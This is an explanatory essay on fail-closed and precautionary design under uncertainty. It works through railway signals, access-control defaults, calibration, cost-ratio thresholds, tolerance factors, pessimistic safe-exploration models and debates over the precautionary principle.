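# Fail-closed design under uncertainty: when poorly known safety parameters should default to stricter controls

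## What fail-closed design means, and how it applies to missing knowledge

Fail-closed design means building a system to deny, stop or shut down when part of it breaks or information it needs is missing. A fail-open system would keep permitting or operating. Railways, process plants and computer systems use fail-closed design mainly to guard against broken parts. Engineers, regulators and AI developers have also extended it to missing knowledge. When the evidence for a safety parameter (a number on which safety depends) is thin or untested, they act as though its true value were on the dangerous side. Examples of safety parameters include the tolerable dose of a chemical, the failure rate of a seal and the ability of an AI model to assist an attacker.

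Applying fail-closed design to missing knowledge demands more than the original rule does, because designers usually can't make a wrong parameter value detectable the way they can a broken wire.

### Failing closed, open, safe and operational

A railway semaphore signal fails closed. A wire holds the arm up at "clear", and if the wire snaps the arm drops under its own weight to the horizontal, which drivers read as stop. Some valves on pipes carrying hazardous substances work on the same plan: power holds the valve open against a spring, and when the power goes the spring shuts it. American railway law turns the idea into a rule about wiring. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Principle, closed circuit* (1968), describes a circuit that normally carries current and that puts whatever it controls into its "most restrictive condition" when the current stops. Another section of the Code of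 Federal Regulations requires this design for all control circuits that affect the safety of train operation. ("Closed" has its electrical sense there. A complete circuit, with current flowing, is what gives a train permission to proceed.)

An electrically locked door that unlocks in a fire fails open. The people inside can leave, but the door no longer keeps anyone out. Engineers would still call it fail-safe, because that term means only that a failure causes little or no harm. Whether a safe door should fail open or closed depends on whether the danger is a fire or a burglar.

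Equipment that must keep working after a fault is designed to be fail-operational. For example, an aircraft may carry three identical navigation units and a circuit that compares them. If one unit disagrees with the other two, the circuit ignores it and the flight continues. After a second fault, the system may switch itself off. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) treats redundancy and fail-safe logic as complementary: spare units keep a function running for as long as they can, and fail-safe logic determines what happens when they no longer can.

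Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that recent publications on automated driving and most automotive safety standards use terms like these without defining them, and that some published definitions are ambiguous.

Fail-closed design presupposes a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing serious harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, which governs automatic train control, defines it as a state in which a failed system cannot kill, injure or sicken anyone, or damage or destroy equipment. A stopped train usually qualifies. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely in the same way, so fail-closed design is hard to apply there. Even a safe state protects only against a particular hazard. As Sakharov points out, cutting the power to a large magnet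 protects the magnet but also sets off a violent physical process.

Fail-closed design also does not cover every fault. For example, a railway signal may use a relay that needs current to show a green light. A cut wire or a flat battery turns the signal red, as intended, but a stray wire touching the relay can feed it current and turn the signal green with a train ahead. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure. One remedy is to make the relay depend on both a positive and a negative circuit, so that a false green requires two stray wires.

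### Permission and exclusion in computer security

In computing, the rule goes back to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it, as "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles* for students of computer security. Glaser may not have invented the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder explain in a footnote that many ideas of the period spread by word of mouth or internal memorandum, and that they credited ideas from other fields to whoever first noticed their use for protecting computers.

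Saltzer and Schroeder's rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Everyone starts without access, and the system identifies the conditions under which it lets someone in. This makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of staff who may open patient records, and the administrator forgets to add a newly hired doctor. The system refuses her and she complains, so the administrator learns of the mistake within a day or so and adds her name. If the hospital instead lists the people who may not open the records, and the administrator forgets to add a nurse who was dismissed last month, the nurse can still read everything and has no reason to report it. That mistake can go unnoticed for years. They add that in any large system some objects will get too little thought, and that a default of no permission is safer for those objects.

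This shifts the burden of proof. On their account, a conservative design rests on arguments for making something accessible, and nobody has to argue for restricting it.

The argument has limits that matter outside computing. Saltzer and Schroeder claim only a tendency, since an administrator can also type a wrong name into the list of permissions, and that mistake can go unnoticed too. The argument also needs a person who knows about the refusal and can complain. A doctor locked out of a record can do so, but a patient who would have benefited from a drug that never reached trials is unlikely to know about it, so excessive strictness can go as unnoticed as excessive permission. Refusal can also do harm in computing. The same paper counts it as a breach of security when an intruder prevents authorized users from working, and a system that shuts down at every fault makes this easier for anyone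 able to cause faults.

### A broken part, a missing reading and a rough number

People often use "uncertainty" to describe three different situations, which a boiler can illustrate. The boiler has a pressure sensor and a trip, a device that cuts the fuel when the pressure gets too high.

In one situation, the relay in the trip burns out. Wiring on the closed circuit principle handles this component failure because the dead relay stops passing current, which shuts the fuel valve.

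In another case, the relay works but the sensor sends nothing, or sends a value outside its possible range. A fail-closed trip treats either as a high reading. Swedish railways use a version of this at private crossings with very little traffic, where a lamp stays lit while no train is near and goes out before one arrives. A power cut or a blown bulb also turns the lamp off, so the farmer waits as he would for a train.

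In the remaining situation, every part works and no field is blank, but people know a parameter only roughly, such as the burst pressure of a boiler shell. The relay is sound and the sensor is accurate, but the trip acts at 8 bar because someone believes the shell bursts at 10, based on tests of two shells.

Sakharov, writing about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, states the fail-closed rule in a form that covers the burnt-out relay and the silent sensor: an "uncertain or invalid protection state" means that operation is not permitted. What worries him most is the latent failure, in which a protection has stopped working and permission to operate continues. He measures the defence against it by diagnostic coverage, the probability that tests reveal an internal failure before the next occasion on which the protection has to act:

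coverage = P(time of detection < time of next demand, given that a failure has occurred).

This coverage is practically zero for the burst pressure, because the boiler can pass its self-test every morning even if it holds the wrong value. A real example occurred at the LHC in September 2008, when an electrical fault developed into an arc, wrecked equipment and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flow substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, which was a planning assumption that no sensor checks.

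To apply the rule to rough numbers, people have to add several things that weren't needed for the broken wire. One is a test of which numbers count as unknown, since a rough figure looks the same as a well-established one when written down.

Another is a distance. A spring-loaded valve has one closed position, but the shell might burst at 9 bar, or 7, or 4, and somebody has to choose how bad a value to assume. Robotics has a precise way of doing this. Let *l*(*x*) be a function that is zero or positive when the state *x* is safe. The controller has only an estimate *x̂* of the true state, together with a set *E* of errors that the estimate might contain. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the safety function by its worst case over that set:

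*l*′(*x̂*) = minimum of *l*(*x̂* + *e*) over all errors *e* in *E*.

If *l*′ is zero or positive, every state consistent with the estimate is safe. In effect, the method treats an obstacle as larger than it is. A robot that estimates it is 1.5 metres from a cliff edge, with an error of up to 0.6 metres, must move as though the edge were 0.9 metres away. The one-line proof assumes that the true error lies in *E*. If the true error is a metre, the calculation still gives a result, but that result no longer guarantees safety.

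A design that defaults to strict controls because a number is rough also needs a way to relax them. Repairing a broken wire restores permission at once, but a rough number stays rough until somebody collects evidence, and the strict default may forbid the activity that would produce it. Recalibration means changing a threshold or margin based on evidence gathered while it was in force.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated estimates

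The test for the set *E* is calibration. An estimate is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out right. Suppose an engineer gives intervals for 100 quantities and claims 90% confidence in each. If she is calibrated, about 90 of the intervals will contain the true value. If only 70 do, she is overconfident, and anyone who built margins from her intervals has taken three times the risk she stated. Here, an uncalibrated estimate is one whose confidence nobody has checked in this way. It may be excellent, but nobody knows how often such estimates are wrong.

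Checking whether an engineer's uncertainty intervals are well calibrated takes many outcomes. A single outcome is not enough, because even an ideal forecaster is sometimes far off, as Valentin (2026) explains in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*. Even with ten outcomes, a perfect forecaster can look overconfident by chance. If the outcomes are independent, an engineer whose 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time will get at least 8 hits out of 10 about 93% of the time. An overconfident engineer whose 90% intervals contain it only 70% of the time will do so about 38% of the time, so a score of 8 out of 10 is weak evidence for either. With 100 intervals, the first engineer will usually score between 84 and 96 and the second between 61 and 79, which makes them easy to tell apart. But many safety parameters concern new substances, new machines or rare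 accidents, for which a hundred comparable outcomes do not exist.

Valentin also proposes a one-sided check that rejects a forecaster whose intervals are too narrow but accepts intervals that are too wide. This suits a robot near a cliff. Used alone, however, the check would pass a forecaster who always answers "between zero and infinity", which is too vague for running a boiler. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on its drawbacks.

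### Misses, false alarms and margins

The threshold is the pressure at which the boiler's trip acts. The margin is the gap deliberately left between that threshold and the best estimate of the limit, so a trip at 8 bar with an estimated burst pressure of 10 bar leaves a margin of 2 bar. A miss is a dangerous case that the safeguard lets through. A false alarm is a harmless case that it stops or flags. Strictly, a device that only rings a bell is an alarm and one that cuts the fuel is an interlock. Sakharov draws this distinction because the bell leaves the decision to a person. Availability is the share of time that the boiler supplies heat.

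Suppose that over 1,000 days the pressure peaks above 8 bar on 4 days, above 7 on 30 days and above 6 on 200 days, and that each shutdown loses half a day of heat. Availability is then 99.8% with a shutdown threshold of 8 bar, 98.5% with 7 and 90% with 6. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 reduces availability by 1.3 percentage points, while lowering it from 7 to 6 reduces it by another 8.5.

The benefit of the extra margin depends on the pressure at which the shell bursts, which nobody knows well. If it bursts at 7.5 bar, a trip at 7 bar will prevent an explosion on the day the pressure would have reached 7.6, and a trip at 8 bar will not. If the shell holds to 10 bar and the pressure would never have climbed that far, all 30 shutdowns at the lower threshold were false alarms. Operators see the same 30 shutdowns in both cases, so they cannot confidently count the false alarms, and complaints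 about them are hard to settle.

When a protection system trips too often, Sakharov recommends better diagnostics, cleaner signals and refined thresholds rather than a weaker requirement. A better pressure sensor would prevent shutdowns caused by noise, but only testing more shells would reduce the uncertainty about the burst pressure.

### The principle in its strongest form

A strict default does not need a well-calibrated estimate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which concerns machines that learn by trying things out, shows formally that a machine stays safe with a badly calibrated model as long as the model errs on the pessimistic side, because the region the model classifies as safe then lies inside the region that is safe. The best argument for fail-closed design is therefore that someone who cannot say how wrong a number is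 may still be able to make it wrong in the harmless direction. This condition is demanding because the model has to be pessimistic about every state and action in the region, and about the quantity that causes the harm.

A defensible fail-closed rule applies when three conditions hold: nobody has checked the estimate of a safety parameter against outcomes, mistaking a dangerous value for a safe one would do much more harm than the opposite mistake, and a safe state exists. Designers then set the control for the worst value that the evidence leaves plausible, and state in advance what evidence would relax it. How much more harm is enough is a matter for the formal argument. The conditions are needed because nearly every number is open to some doubt, so a rule that forbade everything doubtful would never let anything start. The rule considers only plausible values because the worst value anyone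 can imagine would usually rule out everything.

Whether the principle fits a particular case, be it a rocket joint, a food chemical or a language model, turns on five questions:

- What was unknown? A rough parameter calls for different remedies from a dead sensor, and people sometimes guard one quantity with great care while the danger lies in another.
- What was the default? Somebody chose, openly or by habit, what would happen if the evidence stayed inconclusive.
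- What did each error cost? A miss and a false alarm often fall on different people, and the cost of false alarms can include misses later on, once people stop believing the alarm.
- Did a safe state exist? If stopping is itself dangerous, a stricter control may only exchange one hazard for another.
- Did anyone revise the default? A margin that suited the ignorance of its first year may be far too wide, or too narrow, ten years later.

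## The argument for stricter defaults, and its limits

A strict default is worth having when it prevents more harm on average than it causes, and a short calculation gives the break-even point. Uncertainty alone does not justify a strict control. The case for one also depends on what people are uncertain about, how the harm from too loose a control compares with the harm from too strict a one, and what people could learn by waiting.

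### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a town's boiler may run this winter. If she allows it and the shell is defective, the boiler explodes, at a cost *L*. If she forbids it and the shell is sound, the town goes cold for nothing, at a cost *C*. These are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm, and each counts only what the town loses compared with the right decision. Let *p* be the probability that the shell is defective. Allowing the boiler costs *pL* on average and forbidding it costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so forbidding is better when

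*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If the explosion is 99 times as bad as the cold winter, she should forbid the boiler whenever *p* is above 1%. The cut-off is 10% if the explosion is 9 times as bad, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad.

The rule works with rough probabilities. An inspector who is sure that *p* lies between 3% and 20% can forbid the boiler without a more precise estimate. But she can seldom allow it without evidence, because few people who know nothing about a shell would put the chance of a defect below 1%. When wrongly allowing a boiler is much worse than wrongly forbidding it, the burden of proof therefore falls on the owner.

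*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should treat warnings of disaster, defends the use of rough figures. Risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and they cannot avoid using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The title refers to the idea that the worse the possible disaster, the lower the probability that should prompt action. If that threshold falls towards zero, anyone could block any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The essay answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, but this does not solve the problem for disasters whose claimed probability is tiny.

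### Why doubt about a probability is not enough

Suppose the inspector is considering two boilers. Long experience with the first type has shown that 0.5% of its shells are defective. The second came from one of two factories, and she has no idea which. One factory never makes a defective shell, and 1% of the other's shells are defective. She is less certain about the second boiler, but the average of 0% and 1% is also 0.5%, and the expected loss from allowing a boiler is *L* times that average. Both boilers fall below the 1% cut-off, so both should run.

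The same holds for any spread of probabilities with the same average. This is a serious objection to tightening a control simply because the risk is uncertain.

The objection still holds when the decision is repeated. Suppose the town buys 200 boilers of each type, and all 200 of the second type come from the same unknown factory. The chance of at least one defective shell is 63% for the well-known type and only 43% for the other, because there is an even chance that the second factory never makes a defective one. The expected number of defects is one in both cases, but defects of the second type come in clusters. If several explosions in one winter are much worse than the same number spread over many years, that extra harm is the town's reason to be stricter with the second type.

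Stricter defaults are justified only if the missing knowledge raises the average probability of harm, makes errors in one direction worse than errors in the other, or gives people something to gain by waiting.

### Margins on a continuous scale

Many safeguards involve choosing a setting rather than answering yes or no. Suppose a town has to build a flood wall without knowing how high the worst flood will be. Each metre by which the wall falls short costs *L*, and each metre of unneeded height costs *C*. Adding a centimetre pays off if the flood would have topped the wall and wastes money if it would not. The town should keep adding height until

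*L* × P(flood is higher than the wall) = *C* × P(flood is lower than the wall).

At that height, the probability that the wall is high enough equals *L*/(*L* + *C*), so the height is the *L*/(*L* + *C*) quantile of the flood level. If *L* is 99 times *C*, the height is the 99th percentile.

Here greater uncertainty does call for a stricter setting. Suppose the best estimate of the flood level is 4 metres and the possible levels follow a bell curve. The wall should be 4.47 metres high if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and 6.33 metres high if it is 1 metre. The margin is 2.33 standard deviations in both cases, so it grows in proportion to the uncertainty. Unlike the high and low probabilities for the two boilers, the high and low flood levels do not cancel out, because a wall that is a metre too low is 99 times as bad as one that is a metre too high.

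For a limit such as a burst pressure, the danger is that the true value is lower than estimated, so the threshold should be set at the *C*/(*L* + *C*) quantile. With a best estimate of 10 bar and a standard deviation of 1 bar, the system would trip at about 7.7 bar. If *L* and *C* were equal, the best setting would be the median, with no margin however uncertain the limit.

The assumption that losses rise linearly with the size of the error fits a flood better than a boiler. A boiler explosion is just as bad whether the trip was set 0.1 bar too high or 2 bar too high. Suppose the pressure is certain to reach the trip's threshold one day, and an explosion costs 100 times as much as lowering the threshold by 1 bar. The best margin is then 1.5 bar for a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, 2.7 bar for 1 bar and 4.9 bar for 2 bar. The margin still grows with the uncertainty, but less than proportionally.

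People tend to leave too little margin for error, even by their own standards. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports experiments that penalized errors in one direction more than in the other. Participants shifted their estimates to avoid the larger penalty, but by less than their actual knowledge warranted.

### What a few tests can establish

So far the spread has been a known number. In practice, engineers estimate both the average and the spread from tests, and a handful of tests gives only rough estimates. One-sided tolerance factors allow for this. An engineer subtracts *k* sample standard deviations from the sample mean, with *k* large enough to be 95% confident that at least 95% of all parts are stronger than the result. If strengths are normally distributed, *k* is 1/√*n* times the 95th percentile of a noncentral *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of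 freedom and noncentrality 1.645√*n*, where *n* is the number of parts tested.

Suppose the tested parts have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Parts tested | Tolerance factor | Usable strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 58 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 71 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 78 |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 1.645 | 84 |

The last row allows only for real differences between parts. With five tests, the engineer gives up another 26 points of strength because she knows so little, and 25 more tests would recover 20 of them. The table therefore shows in advance how far further evidence should relax the limit.

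The boiler trip in the previous section was based on tests of two shells, and the factor for two tests is 26.3. If those shells burst at an average of 10 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, the formula gives a usable pressure of about −3 bar, so two tests cannot support any threshold at this level of confidence.

The effect of small samples also rebuts part of the objection about the two boilers, even without lopsided costs. Suppose an engineer tests the strength of five parts and sets a limit three sample standard deviations below their mean. If her estimates of the mean and spread were exact, about 1 part in 740 would be weaker than the limit. Once she allows for the error in both, the chance that the next part is weaker is about 1 in 38. Her ignorance of the spread has raised the average probability, which the cost-ratio rule uses.

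All of this assumes that the tested parts resemble the parts in service. No tolerance factor corrects for testing parts from one factory and using parts from another.

When each trial either succeeds or fails and none has failed, a simpler formula applies. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is approximately 3/*n* (the rule of three). After ten trials without a failure, the upper bound is still 26% (the approximation gives 30%). Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

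The bound is easy to misuse because it is the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, while the cost-ratio rule uses the average. After 100 flawless trials, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1 in 102, just under the 1% cut-off. The upper bound would still be about 3%, so an inspector who insists on 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would demand three times as many trials as the cost-ratio rule requires. She might still be right if she had reason to expect a high failure rate from the start, since that would raise her average too.

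### When the analysis itself is wrong

A calculation can also fail because its premises are false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

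Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a million to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, so the report's own figure accounts for less than a tenth of the risk. Ord and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which a claimed risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million.

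If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance that the report has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this range as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many flawed papers are never retracted, but add that the share may be smaller in the hard sciences.

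They divide the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors occur even when people know that lives depend on the arithmetic; studies of hospital drug charts suggest that about 1 to 2% of doses contain an error.

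A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, shows how quickly such errors add up. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the machine would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone making the argument must live on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

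A safety argument can be flawed even when the activity it defends is safe. The method is weakest here, because hardly anyone can say how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. An estimate of 0.1% would therefore permit running the collider and an estimate of 1% would not, but there is little evidence for either.

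*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the danger of black holes at the collider. A figure that small hardly affects the total risk, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the physics behind the figure is wrong.

Doubt about an argument raises the risk estimate here because the claimed risk is close to zero, so almost any alternative is higher. If a report claimed that disaster was 99.99% certain, the same doubt would lower the estimate. The correction rarely matters for everyday risks. Moving from 1 in a million to 11 in a million changes the inspector's decision only if a miss is between about 91,000 and a million times as bad as a false alarm.

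Critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping the pencil would end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. This also partially answers Pascal's mugging, because a claim of disaster with no mechanism gives no more reason to stop than to go ahead. It does not help when the proposed mechanism is plausible but very unlikely.

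A wider safety margin often does little to protect against a flawed argument. Choosing the most cautious value for every parameter, for example, does not help if the model omits a reaction. Independent arguments help more. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would decay at once, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have lasted as long as they have. The conclusion would be wrong only if all of these arguments failed.

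### Experts' intervals are usually too narrow

The best margin depends on how uncertain people are, and they usually underestimate that. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012, first published in 1986) checked how well physicists had judged their own errors in measuring quantities such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. With accurate error estimates, this would happen about 2% of the time. According to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999), it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the quantity. The rate was lower, at 7%, for one set of 306 estimates of particle properties.

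If errors follow a bell curve, a rate of 30% means the true spread is about 2.2 times the stated one. A designer who relied on the stated spread would leave less than half the margin she intended.

Agreement between laboratories is weak evidence that a measured value is correct. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, also reports that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had stated.

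Other experts do no better. In studies summarised by Hammitt and Shlyakhter, people gave ranges meant to contain 98% of the true values, but between 20% and 45% fell outside them. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by some 2,000 national security officials and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Their errors tended to be false positives, so more humility would not always have made them more cautious.

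Overconfidence is not universal, however. Weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities of rain, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Doctors' estimates of their patients' chances of survival are reasonably good too. This is a reason to check an estimator's track record, if one exists, before widening their estimate.

It is hard to say how far to widen an interval. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a correction based on past errors. Under a bell curve, about 5% of results lie more than two standard deviations from the estimate. The corrected figure is about 25% for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for forecasts of population and energy use. Even a well-founded average correction will be wrong for many individual estimates. *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025),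 a post on a statistics blog, cites an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which twice as many true values fell outside people's 50% ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the error varied so much between questions and between individuals.

After many announced results failed to hold up, particle physicists raised the threshold for taking a discovery seriously. The chance of seeing such a result without new physics now had to be lower than that of a five-standard-deviation fluctuation.

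### Erring on the pessimistic side

The previous section mentioned that a machine can stay safe with a badly calibrated model if the model errs on the pessimistic side. The exact condition compares the danger that the model predicts with the danger that really follows. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, the measure of danger is *G* = γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and *N* is the number of steps before the machine breaks a safety limit. *G* is near 1 when a violation is close and 0 when the machine can avoid one for ever. For each action in each state, the model predicts a set of possible next states. The machine remains safe if

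the highest *G* in the predicted set ≥ the *G* of the state that really follows,

for every state and every action, with *G* in each case assuming the best available next move.

The model's predictions can therefore omit the true next state, as long as they include one at least as dangerous. The paper states this condition in its discussion without a separate proof, but its main theorems assume that the predictions include the true next state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts its machines with a deliberately pessimistic policy and likewise assumes a well-calibrated model.

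Meeting the condition takes some knowledge. A crane operator who does not know what is in a crate can assume that it is solid lead. This works because she knows the crate's size, that its cargo is no denser than lead, and that a heavier load is more dangerous to lift. The same assumption is unsafe if the danger is that wind will blow the crate off a ship's deck, because a lighter crate is easier to blow away.

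*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of their actions, similarly argues that automated pessimism helps only if the system's measure of uncertainty captures the errors that matter for the decision. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated in the rare situations where accidents happen. A measure that rises whenever a scene looks unusual may cause needless interventions in ordinary use.

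Pessimistic assumptions can also do harm, and the harm can appear suddenly as they become stricter. One experiment in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* simulated an object that had to stay within limits on its position and speed. The program had to assume a maximum for how sharply the outcome could change between similar situations, and the true maximum was 1.73. With an assumed maximum of 1.73 or 1.90, the program found the whole safe region. With 2.00, about 16% above the true value, it found 1% of the region and stopped. It could collect data only in places already shown to be safe, and under the stricter assumption those data no longer showed that anything nearby was safe, so the program could not gather the evidence that would have justified relaxing the assumption. The paper recommends starting with a high figure and lowering it gradually,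 but never below the true value, which the user does not know.

With better information, a strict control can block fewer harmless actions. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to avoid spilling the contents of a bottle. One of its predictive models learned from colour images alone and underestimated the risk of spills, while the other had additional sensor data. The researchers set a threshold for each model that limited how often it would allow a spill, then tested both with full and empty bottles, 50 runs each. Tilting an empty bottle is harmless, and the robot went ahead with it in 60% of runs when using the better-informed model, compared with 18% when using the model with images alone.

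### Waiting for evidence

The cost-ratio rule treats the decision as final. If people can decide again later, a temporary restriction may be the best choice even when the rule favours permission. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley, and Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

Suppose a new chemical would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two decades, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it at any time does irreversible damage of 16. Releasing it now is worth 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.4 on average, which is better than the 0 from banning it permanently. But if ten years of laboratory work would show whether it is harmful, a regulator could wait and release it only if it is harmless. This gives up the first decade's benefit but is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average, so a regulator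 who compares only immediate release with a permanent ban would miss the best option.

The advantage depends on the evidence arriving. If the laboratory work has less than a 44% chance of giving an answer, releasing the chemical now is better. If regulators could withdraw it at the first sign of trouble and the damage would then heal, releasing it might be the best way to find out whether it is safe. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug to be approved. The argument therefore supports a temporary restriction, with research carried out in the meantime.

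Overconfidence leads people to undervalue such research. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give an example with an unknown quantity θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s* and *s*. One option always yields 0 and the other yields 1 − θ, so the second is better unless θ is above 1. For *s* of at least 1, learning the true value of θ before choosing is worth *s*/4 + 1/(4*s*) − 1/2 on average. An analyst who thinks *s* is 1 will conclude that research is worth nothing, because no result could change the decision. If *s* is really 4, the research is worth 0.56. They also construct a case in which greater uncertainty makes information less valuable. But when the risk is proportional to the unknown quantity, as it often is with toxic substances, more uncertainty makes research more valuable.

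### The precautionary principle and its critics

In environmental and health policy, the case for strict defaults is usually called the precautionary principle. It has appeared in treaties since the 1980s, but the wording varies considerably. According to the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes an even stronger version, which would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

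The Rio Declaration's wording of the precautionary principle adds little to the cost-ratio rule, which can easily justify acting on a 5% chance of harm. The strongest wording departs from that rule because it applies regardless of how likely the catastrophe is or how much is lost by imposing the restriction.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower defence based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. As a general rule it is absurd, since it would forbid crossing a quiet street to collect a fortune. Building on John Rawls, Gardiner argued that maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. He added that the outcomes must be realistic. A new food colouring might meet these conditions because few people would miss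 it, but a new cancer drug would not, because patients care a great deal about the possible gain.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because precautions carry risks too. Banning a pesticide may prevent cancers, but if the ban also lets malaria spread, a rule against every risky step forbids both the pesticide and the ban.

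Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, replies to this objection with a requirement of proportionality. He asks people to state how serious a harm and how much evidence would trigger a precaution, and then to apply the same test to the precaution itself. If the ban fails the same test as the pesticide, that version of the principle cannot justify the ban. Among the precautions that pass, people should choose the least costly. This makes the principle consistent, but it may leave no guidance when both the activity and the ban fail.

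The cost-ratio rule addresses Sunstein's point by including the harm a restriction does in *C*. For a ban that would prevent 1,000 deaths if the pesticide is dangerous but cause 1 death if it is harmless, the cut-off is about 0.1%. If the ban would cause 100 deaths when the pesticide is harmless, the cut-off rises to about 9%. In practice, regulators may leave out some of these harms, such as those from real warnings that people ignore once they stop believing an alarm. They may also count the same uncertainty more than once by stacking several cautious assumptions.

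Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tries to prove that the principle conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. He had earlier defended it with Sandin and other colleagues in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, which answers complaints including that it is ill-defined and absolutist.

An example illustrates one of his two theorems. Suppose two pesticides each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of a poor harvest and a 39% chance of a good one, while the second has a 39% chance of a poor harvest and a 60% chance of a good one. Everyone would choose the second. But one version of the principle treats two options as equally good whenever a catastrophe is equally likely under both, which contradicts this choice. A defender can drop that clause and use the harvest to break the tie.

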